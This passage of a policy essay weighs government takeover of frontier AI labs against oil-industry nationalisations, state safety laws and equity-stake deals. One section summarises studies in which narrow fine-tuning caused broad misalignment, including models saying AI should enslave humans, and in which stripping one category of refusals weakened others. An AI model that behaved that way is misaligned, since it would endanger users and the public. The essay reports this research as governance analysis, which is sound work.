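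A federal owner could probably escape most of the rest. Both laws deal with "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Both exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the government ran the lab, it could argue that everything the lab lawfully did fell under this exclusion. A court might read the exclusion more narrowly, but none has yet had to decide.

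California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so federal officials could override part of it by contract without taking over the lab.

The RAISE Act would also seem not to cover a lab that became part of a federal agency. The law applies to a "person", and its list of what counts as a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A lab that remained a corporation with the government as its main shareholder might still be covered, because the list includes corporations. New York also exempted Empire AI, a research consortium the state supports, which is a small example of a government regulating its own project less strictly.

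Even without these exclusions, states have limited power over the federal government. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that federal installations in Kentucky did not need the state's air-pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly required it. Congress changed the law the following year. It would have to pass a similar law to make a government AI lab follow state safety laws.

### What a new owner could change

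Safety training comes closest to surviving a takeover without the new owner's help, because the owner could switch off the filters that many labs run alongside their models but couldn't simply switch off trained refusals. A foreign government that copied a lab's weights would get the trained refusals but not the lab's filters or its checks on suspicious accounts.

The government would take over testing along with the staff and equipment. It might test for some dangers better than a private lab can, because it has classified knowledge about weapons. But the duty to publish results applies only when a lab "deploys" a model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party. If only the lab's new owner used the model, the lab could argue that it had not deployed it. Labs can also leave out information if publishing it would harm national security, although they have to explain the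 omission as far as secrecy allows.

Outside evaluators depend on the lab for access. SB 53 requires a lab to describe its approach to using third parties but does not require it to use them. A state owner could let the evaluators' contracts lapse or admit only those with security clearances. It might have good reasons to do this for a model with military uses, but the public would then know less about the evaluation results.

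A lab's managers usually decide whether to delay a release, as when Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026. After a takeover, officials would decide. They might delay releases more often, since they would not need to win customers, and the June 2026 order on Fable 5 showed that the government is sometimes more cautious than a lab. But the government would also be the customer, with its own reasons to want a model quickly.

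Employees who objected to any of this would have limited protection. SB 53 bars labs from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. But this protection also excludes lawful federal activity, so a researcher who reported a lawful military use as dangerous might not be covered.

### An order to remove refusals

A private lab could resist a government order to remove refusals from its model on several grounds. Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A New York judge refused to compel Apple in one case, saying that Congress had chosen not to give courts that authority. The government would be in a stronger position with an AI lab, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets it compel companies to do some things.

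Forcing a lab to retrain a model to remove its limits also raises a free speech question. If choosing how a model answers is like editing a newspaper, the government would be making the company express values it rejects. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled.

None of these objections would help after a takeover, because the government would be instructing a lab it controlled rather than compelling a private company to change its model. The former owners' main remaining claim would be for compensation.

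Officials would probably describe the order narrowly, perhaps asking for a model that helps with lawful military tasks but otherwise behaves as before. But training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one quick method greatly reduced a model's refusals but lowered its performance on military tasks by about 2 per cent on average. The paper concludes that removing refusals completely would mean redoing the later stages of training without any safety examples. That would be a much broader change than officials had asked for.

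### Does narrow retraining change other behaviour?

Training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

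The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. The model seemed to learn something about the purpose of the bad behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. If so, training a model on military requests might have fewer side effects when the examples make clear that the requests have a lawful purpose.

Later work found the problem less common than the original result suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20 per cent figure came from eight questions that the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6 per cent.

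Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on flawed code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They gave the models 240 sentences to complete. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the one trained on flawed code described threatening the person with a gun.

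Only two of the 12 models became consistently worse, but both had more than 200 billion weights, and frontier labs' models are probably at least that large. The models that behaved best before training also tended to deteriorate most.

The side effects appeared late in training, so researchers could avoid them by stopping early. In five of the seven cases where they occurred, the model still learned at least 90 per cent of the task. In the other two, it learned 75 and 87 per cent.

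In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found that none clearly produced better general behaviour when models had fitted their training examples equally well. This is compatible with the evidence for early stopping if stopping early works by leaving the model slightly worse at its new task. A government that insisted on complete obedience might not accept such a model.

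An earlier experiment, reported in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025), is closer to what a government might order. The researchers trained two small models to stop refusing requests in one category and measured how often the models still refused requests in others. The table below shows the percentage of requests refused when the category was "safety". For the last column, the researchers also trained the models on examples of refusals from the other categories.

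| Model and type of request | Before | After removing safety refusals | With extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, safety | 94 | 37 | 41 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 70 |
| Mistral, bias | 97 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen, safety | 98 | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Qwen, bias | 100 | 62 | 70 |

Removing the safety refusals also removed most of the cybersecurity refusals, which were not targeted. The extra examples fully restored the cybersecurity refusals in Mistral but only partly in Qwen. Removing only the cybersecurity refusals did less damage, reducing safety refusals from 94 to 64 per cent in Mistral and from 98 to 91 per cent in Qwen. The side effects of an order would therefore depend heavily on which refusals it covered.

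A model that refuses less isn't necessarily malicious, and these models were tiny compared with a frontier lab's. But a government that wanted help with, say, planning air strikes could end up with a model that was also more willing to help an employee steal data.

Testing would catch some of these changes if it was broad enough. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues retrained eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in very different ways, so testers who relied on that score could miss the most important problem. Control models trained on the same prompts but with good answers showed almost no bad effects, so the harm came from the content of the answers rather than from retraining itself.

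A model that passes its tests may not be fully repaired. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects results on several remedies. Three that developers use in practice reduced the bad behaviour, but particular prompts, including harmless ones, still triggered some of it.

A government could probably retrain a model for a narrow purpose without ruining it, if skilled people chose the examples, stopped training at the right point and tested the result widely. The lab's alignment researchers would do that work, and jhallard expects them to be the first to leave over such an order. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026, so the size of the side effects in a frontier lab is uncertain.

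### The case for a single national project

A takeover could also make AI safer, because competition gives labs a reason to cut corners. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the American government brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of mental work, into one project under its control. It doesn't say whether the government should do this, but it argues that a single project would have one important advantage, because it could set the same thresholds for pausing everywhere without the risk that a careless competitor would gain from them.

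Security might improve too. RAND found that without government help, labs may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing their model weights. A single project would also have fewer sites to guard.

Taking over one lab would not bring these benefits, because its rivals would carry on. The government would have to absorb all the leading labs or stop the others from training frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it might stop them by using the Defense Production Act to claim the necessary computing power, but notes that experts dispute whether this is feasible. Either way, the project would still be racing foreign labs, some of them only months behind.

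The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a warning that a project without domestic competitors may not stop even when it no longer has a serious foreign rival. It had no American competitors, and many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the project continued.

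Secrecy did not keep the Manhattan Project's designs safe, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed them to the Soviet Union. Somebody also obtained hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017. Government help would probably make a lab harder to steal from, but it would not rule out theft.

A single national project would also remove an existing check on unsafe labs. jhallard recalls that senior staff who disagreed with OpenAI about safety left and founded Anthropic. A researcher with similar doubts would then have no American competitor to join or start.

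### Seven safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, then proposed seven safeguards:

- **Reporting.** Technical teams report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.
- **Pauses.** Any technical employee can briefly halt a training run, but a longer pause needs more senior approval. The president can also order a halt.
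- **A board.** Civilian experts approve or block the largest training runs and the use of new models inside the project. Congress gives their decisions legal force.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the project follows its own rules, and a different one estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
- **A geopolitics division.** Specialists follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises.
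- **Verification.** A separate project develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much AI systems may do to develop their successors.

During the Piper Alpha fire, managers nearby hesitated to shut down without permission. The rule on pauses addresses this kind of failure. It would let a junior employee pause first and explain within the hour. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but longer pauses would need senior approval, which would limit the harm.

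Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. A large majority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that had created the project to stay ahead of China would be under great pressure to relax this standard.

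### Would Norway's formula work for AI?

Like Norway's regulator, the proposed board would have power over the operator. It would be stronger than one of the bodies it is modelled on, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can make recommendations about American nuclear weapons plants but can't compel the Department of Energy to accept them. The audit and risk teams would be less like Norway's regulator because they would work inside the project, and their staff's careers might depend on the people they were checking.

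The president would also be in charge of the project while choosing the members of the board that oversees it, if that board followed the nuclear boards that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as models. The Senate would have to confirm the president's choices. That is better than Venezuela's arrangement in 2012, when one man ran both the ministry and the company, but the board's independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is one of the models. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

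Norway's regulator also supervised the foreign companies drilling in the same waters as Statoil, so it could see whether Statoil was doing worse than they were. The board of a single AI project would have no similar project to compare it with, at least inside the United States. Ending competition, the main benefit of a central project, would therefore make the project harder to regulate.

The Stanford studies suggest that separation needs both political competition and capable institutions. The United States has plenty of political competition, but few people outside the labs know enough about frontier AI to judge a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from government testing bodies and independent groups such as METR, which evaluates models, but acknowledges that few people understand both auditing and AI.

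In this narrow respect, America looks uncomfortably like the countries where reform was hardest. The studies advise countries that lack regulators to keep the functions together until they have more. That may be sensible for an oil industry, but it would be a dangerous way to learn to control a technology whose worst accident might be irreversible.

Timing may be the biggest obstacle. Norway created its regulator in the same year as its state oil company, Statoil, before the company had any power to resist. Most of the safeguards for an AI project could also be ready in advance, but the board's authority would need an act of Congress. If the government seized a lab during a crisis, or acquired one through a bailout, it would probably control the models months or years before Congress agreed on who should supervise them.

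## Could a deal short of seizure satisfy both sides?

Oil states and companies made many deals that stopped short of a takeover, and some lasted for decades. People are now proposing similar deals for AI labs. OpenAI has offered the American government shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of every large AI company. Such a deal can last only if it gives the state enough of what it wants and each side can hold the other to it.

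### What the oil deals looked like

Suppose a field produces 100 barrels and the company needs the value of 40 to cover its costs, leaving a profit worth 60 barrels. Under an equal split, the state and the company get 30 each. If the state raises its tax on profits to 65 per cent, it gets 39 and the company keeps 21.

A production-sharing contract can divide the money the same way. Indonesia, which pioneered these contracts in the 1960s, typically let the company keep up to 40 per cent of the oil to cover its costs and took 65 per cent of the rest. In the example, the state again gets 39 barrels and the company 21. But the state owns the oil in the ground, the company is only its contractor, and the state can sell its 39 barrels to anyone.

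Under a service contract, the state keeps all the oil and pays the company a fee. *The Political Economy of Oil Production in Latin America* (Manzano and Monaldi, 2008) describes a version in which the fee varies with the oil price and with increases in production. A minority stake makes the state a part-owner, so it shares the profits and usually the costs. Kenya and Ghana have used a newer form called "back-in participation", which Mahdavi describes in a blog post for ISEP, an energy policy institute. The state waits until a company has found oil, then pays part of the company's past costs in exchange for a share of production.

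| Arrangement | Example | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Equal profit split | Venezuela, 1948 | 10 years, until a tax rise |
| Equal profit split | Saudi Arabia, 1950 | 20 years, until a tax rise |
| Rising taxes | Venezuela, 1958 | 17 years, until nationalisation |
| Minority stake | Saudi Arabia, 1973 | Little more than a year, until the state took 60 per cent |
| Production sharing | Indonesia, 1960s | Still in use, on terms that have changed several times |
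| Production sharing | Sakhalin-2, Russia, 1994 | 12 years, until a state company bought control |
| Service contracts | Venezuela, 1992 to 1997 | 9 to 14 years, until the state demanded majority ownership |

The minority stake lasted the shortest time. The Gulf states' 1972 agreement gave them 25 per cent immediately and 51 per cent by 1982, but Saudi Arabia refused to wait that long after oil prices quadrupled.

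Production sharing lasted longest in Indonesia, although the state raised its share of the remaining oil from 65 to 85 per cent in the mid-1970s. Politicians found it harder to accuse a contractor of owning the nation's oil. But these contracts can still cause resentment. Mahdavi notes that in 2014 someone leaked a Tanzanian gas contract with Norway's Statoil, and local media said the company was cheating the government out of almost $1 billion.

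### Venezuela's share reaches 94 per cent

Manzano and Monaldi estimate that the Venezuelan state took about 50 per cent of oil profits from 1943 to 1958 and 94 per cent in 1974. The state nationalised the industry the next year.

By then a takeover could bring in very little extra money, so money alone can't explain the decision. Most of the companies' concessions were due to expire in 1983, and the 1971 law had already settled that their equipment would pass to the state. Control of the industry was the main thing the government still lacked.

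Venezuela's higher taxes seem to have delayed nationalisation, because the state could get most of the profit without running the fields. But they also seem to have made the eventual takeover easier. The companies had stopped exploring and sent most of their foreign staff home, so the government had less to lose by replacing them.

Britain also changed its terms repeatedly, but without expelling the companies. According to Manzano and Monaldi, it introduced a special tax on North Sea oil profits at 45 per cent and raised it to 75 per cent when prices rose in the 1970s. In the 1990s, as the fields ran down, it cut the rate to 50 per cent for existing projects and abolished the tax for new ones. It added a 10 per cent charge in 2002. Britain's willingness to cut taxes as well as raise them gave companies a reason to keep investing. Even so, one study they cite found that allowing for uncertainty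 about tax changes lowered the estimated value of North Sea projects by up to 20 per cent.

In Bolivia, the state lost out under a deal that nobody had broken. Its share of the oil price fell from 37 per cent in 1996–98 to 15 per cent in 2002–04, while the price rose from $19 to about $33 a barrel, so it received about $5 a barrel instead of $7. Manzano and Monaldi explain that Latin American governments had offered low rates in the 1990s to attract investors, and that much of the new production came from those contracts. Bolivia nationalised its oil and gas in 2006. The companies had kept to the original terms, but this did not protect them once the state had come to regard those terms as absurd.

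### When the company offers better terms first

Mahdavi concludes that companies can lower the risk of nationalisation by renegotiating before a government forces them to. The main example is Aramco's agreement to split profits equally with Saudi Arabia, whose government accepted the new terms as "a complete satisfaction of all outstanding claims and demands". By 1952 Aramco had gone further and was dividing the profits before it paid American tax. The state did not take a majority stake for another 22 years.

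The evidence for this finding is thin. It comes mainly from comparing Saudi Arabia with Iran, and Mahdavi's statistics don't measure whether companies offered to renegotiate. The Saudi government may have had other reasons to wait, such as its reliance on American protection. Still, the timing of the Iranian dispute fits the finding, since Anglo-Iranian offered an equal split of profits only after the public had turned against the company.

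A generous offer can also go out of date quickly. In Mahdavi's account for ISEP, the Shah accepted a higher tax rate from the oil companies in 1971 as a fair deal. The companies then gave Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the Emirates better terms. This angered the Shah, who demanded a new arrangement and took over the industry in 1973. A company that deals with several governments therefore has to consider how each will react to the others' terms.

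The companies could not rely on a written promise either. Libya agreed in its concessions with Texaco and Standard Oil of California not to change the terms without the companies' consent, but it nationalised the concessions anyway. Manzano and Monaldi argue that outside pressure has usually done more than domestic law to protect oil investors in developing countries. This pressure came at first from the big companies acting together and from powerful home governments, and later from arbitration, investment treaties and loans that the state repaid from oil exports.

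They give few examples of states whose own institutions made promises to investors believable, among them Brazil, Chile and Norway. They say this requires laws that limit what the government can change, limits that are hard to change, and independent courts or similar bodies that enforce those limits.

### OpenAI offers the government 5 per cent

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but that Anthropic was not in talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested the idea to the administration in early 2025.

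OpenAI would donate the shares, possibly to a "Public Wealth Fund" like the one it proposed in April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), that fund would invest in AI developers and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.

In early talks, OpenAI proposed giving the Trump administration a 5 per cent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes, perhaps through Trump accounts, which are government-backed investment accounts for children. But Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. The two sides had set no terms and do not seem to have reached an agreement since.

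The offer would give the public very little money at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion. At that price, a 5 per cent stake is worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American, and the fund could not pay that out without selling the shares.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and argues that a stake in such companies is closer to a bailout than a wealth fund. That is an overstatement for donated shares, which cost taxpayers nothing. But owning them would give the government another reason to rescue the company if it got into trouble.

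A 5 per cent stake would also give the government little control unless it came with special rights. In 2025 the government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without a board seat. It also obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some plant closures. It is unclear whether officials would want the same from AI labs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A golden share with a veto over model releases would give the government far more control than the 5 per cent stake.

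Altman says OpenAI made the offer because he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. But in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, which produced it, raised the possibility that Altman wanted to win the government over. The timing makes this plausible, since the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

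If OpenAI gave up shares in the hope of lenient treatment, it could not enforce the bargain. It would lose the shares permanently, but officials could tighten the rules the next month. Aramco's owners kept buying its oil after they sold to the Saudi state, which was a more definite benefit.

### Sanders's half

Sanders published the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes its terms. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations so that the tax applied only to those. A seven-member board, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund, which could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies.

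Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts this compulsory tax with the voluntary stakes Trump prefers. Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, and the bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the shares' average value each year. At that valuation, Congress could spend $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per person, which matches Sanders's estimate of the annual payment.

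But the fund couldn't sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Companies still spending heavily on new models are unlikely to pay out that much soon.

The control would be more substantial than the income. With half of the votes, the fund could block almost any decision put to shareholders, and Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful AI projects. But the president would choose the board members, and in 2026 the administration was in open dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies concerned.

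Sanders's plan is hardly a deal short of seizure, because it would take half of a company's shares without payment. That is expropriation, and it becomes nationalisation if the shares carry enough votes to give the government control. Calling it a tax might let the government avoid compensating the owners, because American courts usually treat taxes differently from takings. A tax this large on a single industry would almost certainly be challenged in court.

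Investors would also doubt that it would happen only once, since Venezuela's "half" became 65 per cent and eventually 94. The Hoover Institution, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that the 1935 Social Security Act was meant to build up a large reserve, but Congress had largely abandoned that plan within four years. Canada's public pension fund is better protected, because changing its law requires the federal government's consent and broad agreement among the provinces. Sanders's fund would have no such protection, since an ordinary vote in a later Congress could remove its bans on selling shares and on bailouts.

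The Hoover Institution also notes that Norway's fund came from oil, while AI's value depends on companies continuing to innovate. That makes the fear of a second tax more damaging, because a lab that stopped investing would soon own only outdated models.

### Control without ownership

Some AI governance researchers expect the American government to gain control of labs step by step without buying or seizing them, a process they call "soft nationalisation". The government could vet staff, require security measures, restrict customers, direct the use of computing power or limit what labs develop. Each measure might look like ordinary regulation, but together the measures could amount to operating control.

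Much of what happened in 2026 fits this description, including the export order on Anthropic's models and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contracts. These measures gave the government a good deal of what it wanted without requiring it to compensate any owners.

The closest oil equivalent is Venezuela's rising taxes. The state left the companies in place and gradually took more from them, and the arrangement set no limit on how much it could take. A lab facing one new demand after another might cut its long-term investment, as the oil companies did.

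An American lab has better protection, however, because it can challenge individual orders in court, as Anthropic did with some success. The government also has a reason for restraint that Venezuela lacked. Manzano and Monaldi argue that states are less likely to break their promises when they need new investment. Labs need it constantly, so an administration that wants them to stay ahead of China has to avoid frightening investors for long.

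Soft nationalisation may not stay soft. If officials came to believe that AI threatened the country's survival, they would care much less about legal obstacles and cost. The government might then add controls until the owners' position was little different in practice from having been bought out.

### Spreading the shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a plan that would make seizure harder. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments all over the world. A single country might be allowed to hold as much as 20 per cent. The host government could still regulate the companies and block unsafe products, but it would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

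Bostrom expects powerful shareholders in many countries to defend the company's property because they would lose money if a government took it. Rival states could also buy a share instead of resenting their exclusion. In a project owned by the American government, about 96 per cent of the world's population would have no stake.

Oil nationalisations give limited support to the idea that widespread ownership deters seizure. Iraq nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company despite its British, Dutch, French and American owners, and Argentina took control of YPF even though investors around the world held its shares.

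American shareholders in an American lab could vote in the country's elections, which foreign shareholders could not do in these countries, and many would hold their shares through pension funds. Most of the protection in Bostrom's model would therefore probably come from American shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic would gain some of it by selling shares to the public, as they plan to.

Bostrom's share classes could undermine this protection. As an illustration, he suggests that some shares might carry one vote and others 1,000, with the 1,000-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. If a company had 990 one-vote shares and 10 with 1,000 votes each, those 10 would carry 91 per cent of the votes. A government could then take control by seizing 1 per cent of the shares, leaving nearly all the small shareholders untouched. Bostrom would also prefer to spread the votes widely,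 and the plan depends heavily on that.

His other safeguard is to put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. An oilfield would be better collateral, since a data centre loses much of its value within a few years unless its owner keeps adding new equipment.

Bostrom's promises would be more believable in the United States than in most oil states, because the Constitution already requires the government to pay for property it takes and independent courts enforce this. But Congress can repeal a law that promises not to nationalise. When Congress changed rules that regulators had promised to some savings banks, the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government was liable for damages, but the new rules stayed in force. A contract with a lab would probably work the same way, so the government could still break its promise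 but would owe damages.

The plan would satisfy a government that mainly wanted to keep dangerous products off the market. It would not have satisfied the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, because the company would still decide whom to serve and on what terms.

### Officials who understand the business

Even a state that owns a large share may not control much. Yew and colleagues note that new contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal authority, but many of them could not examine what the companies were doing. They quote an older study's warning that such countries might have only "token authority". ISEP's most extreme example is the state oil company of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which did little except collect taxes and royalties from private producers.

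A board that held half the votes in every big AI company would face the same difficulty. Its seven members could vote against a training run, but they would have to rely on the lab's own staff to tell them what the run was for and how risky it was.

Mahdavi recommends placing government officials inside oil companies, where they can attend technical meetings and learn the real costs. Officials inside an AI lab would probably learn more than they would from the reports a shareholder receives. But in Vernon's account, the host government also gains bargaining power over the company by learning the business. Officials who understand it well enough to trust the company would also be better able to run it without the owners.

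The United States has used something like a service contract in nuclear weapons research since 1943. The government has owned the Los Alamos laboratory from the start, and the University of California ran it alone until 2006, when a group that included the university took over. The staff work for the contractor, so their pay doesn't have to follow civil-service scales. The arrangement has outlasted nearly every oil deal, partly because the government had no private owner to push out. To copy it for AI, the government would have to build or buy a frontier lab.
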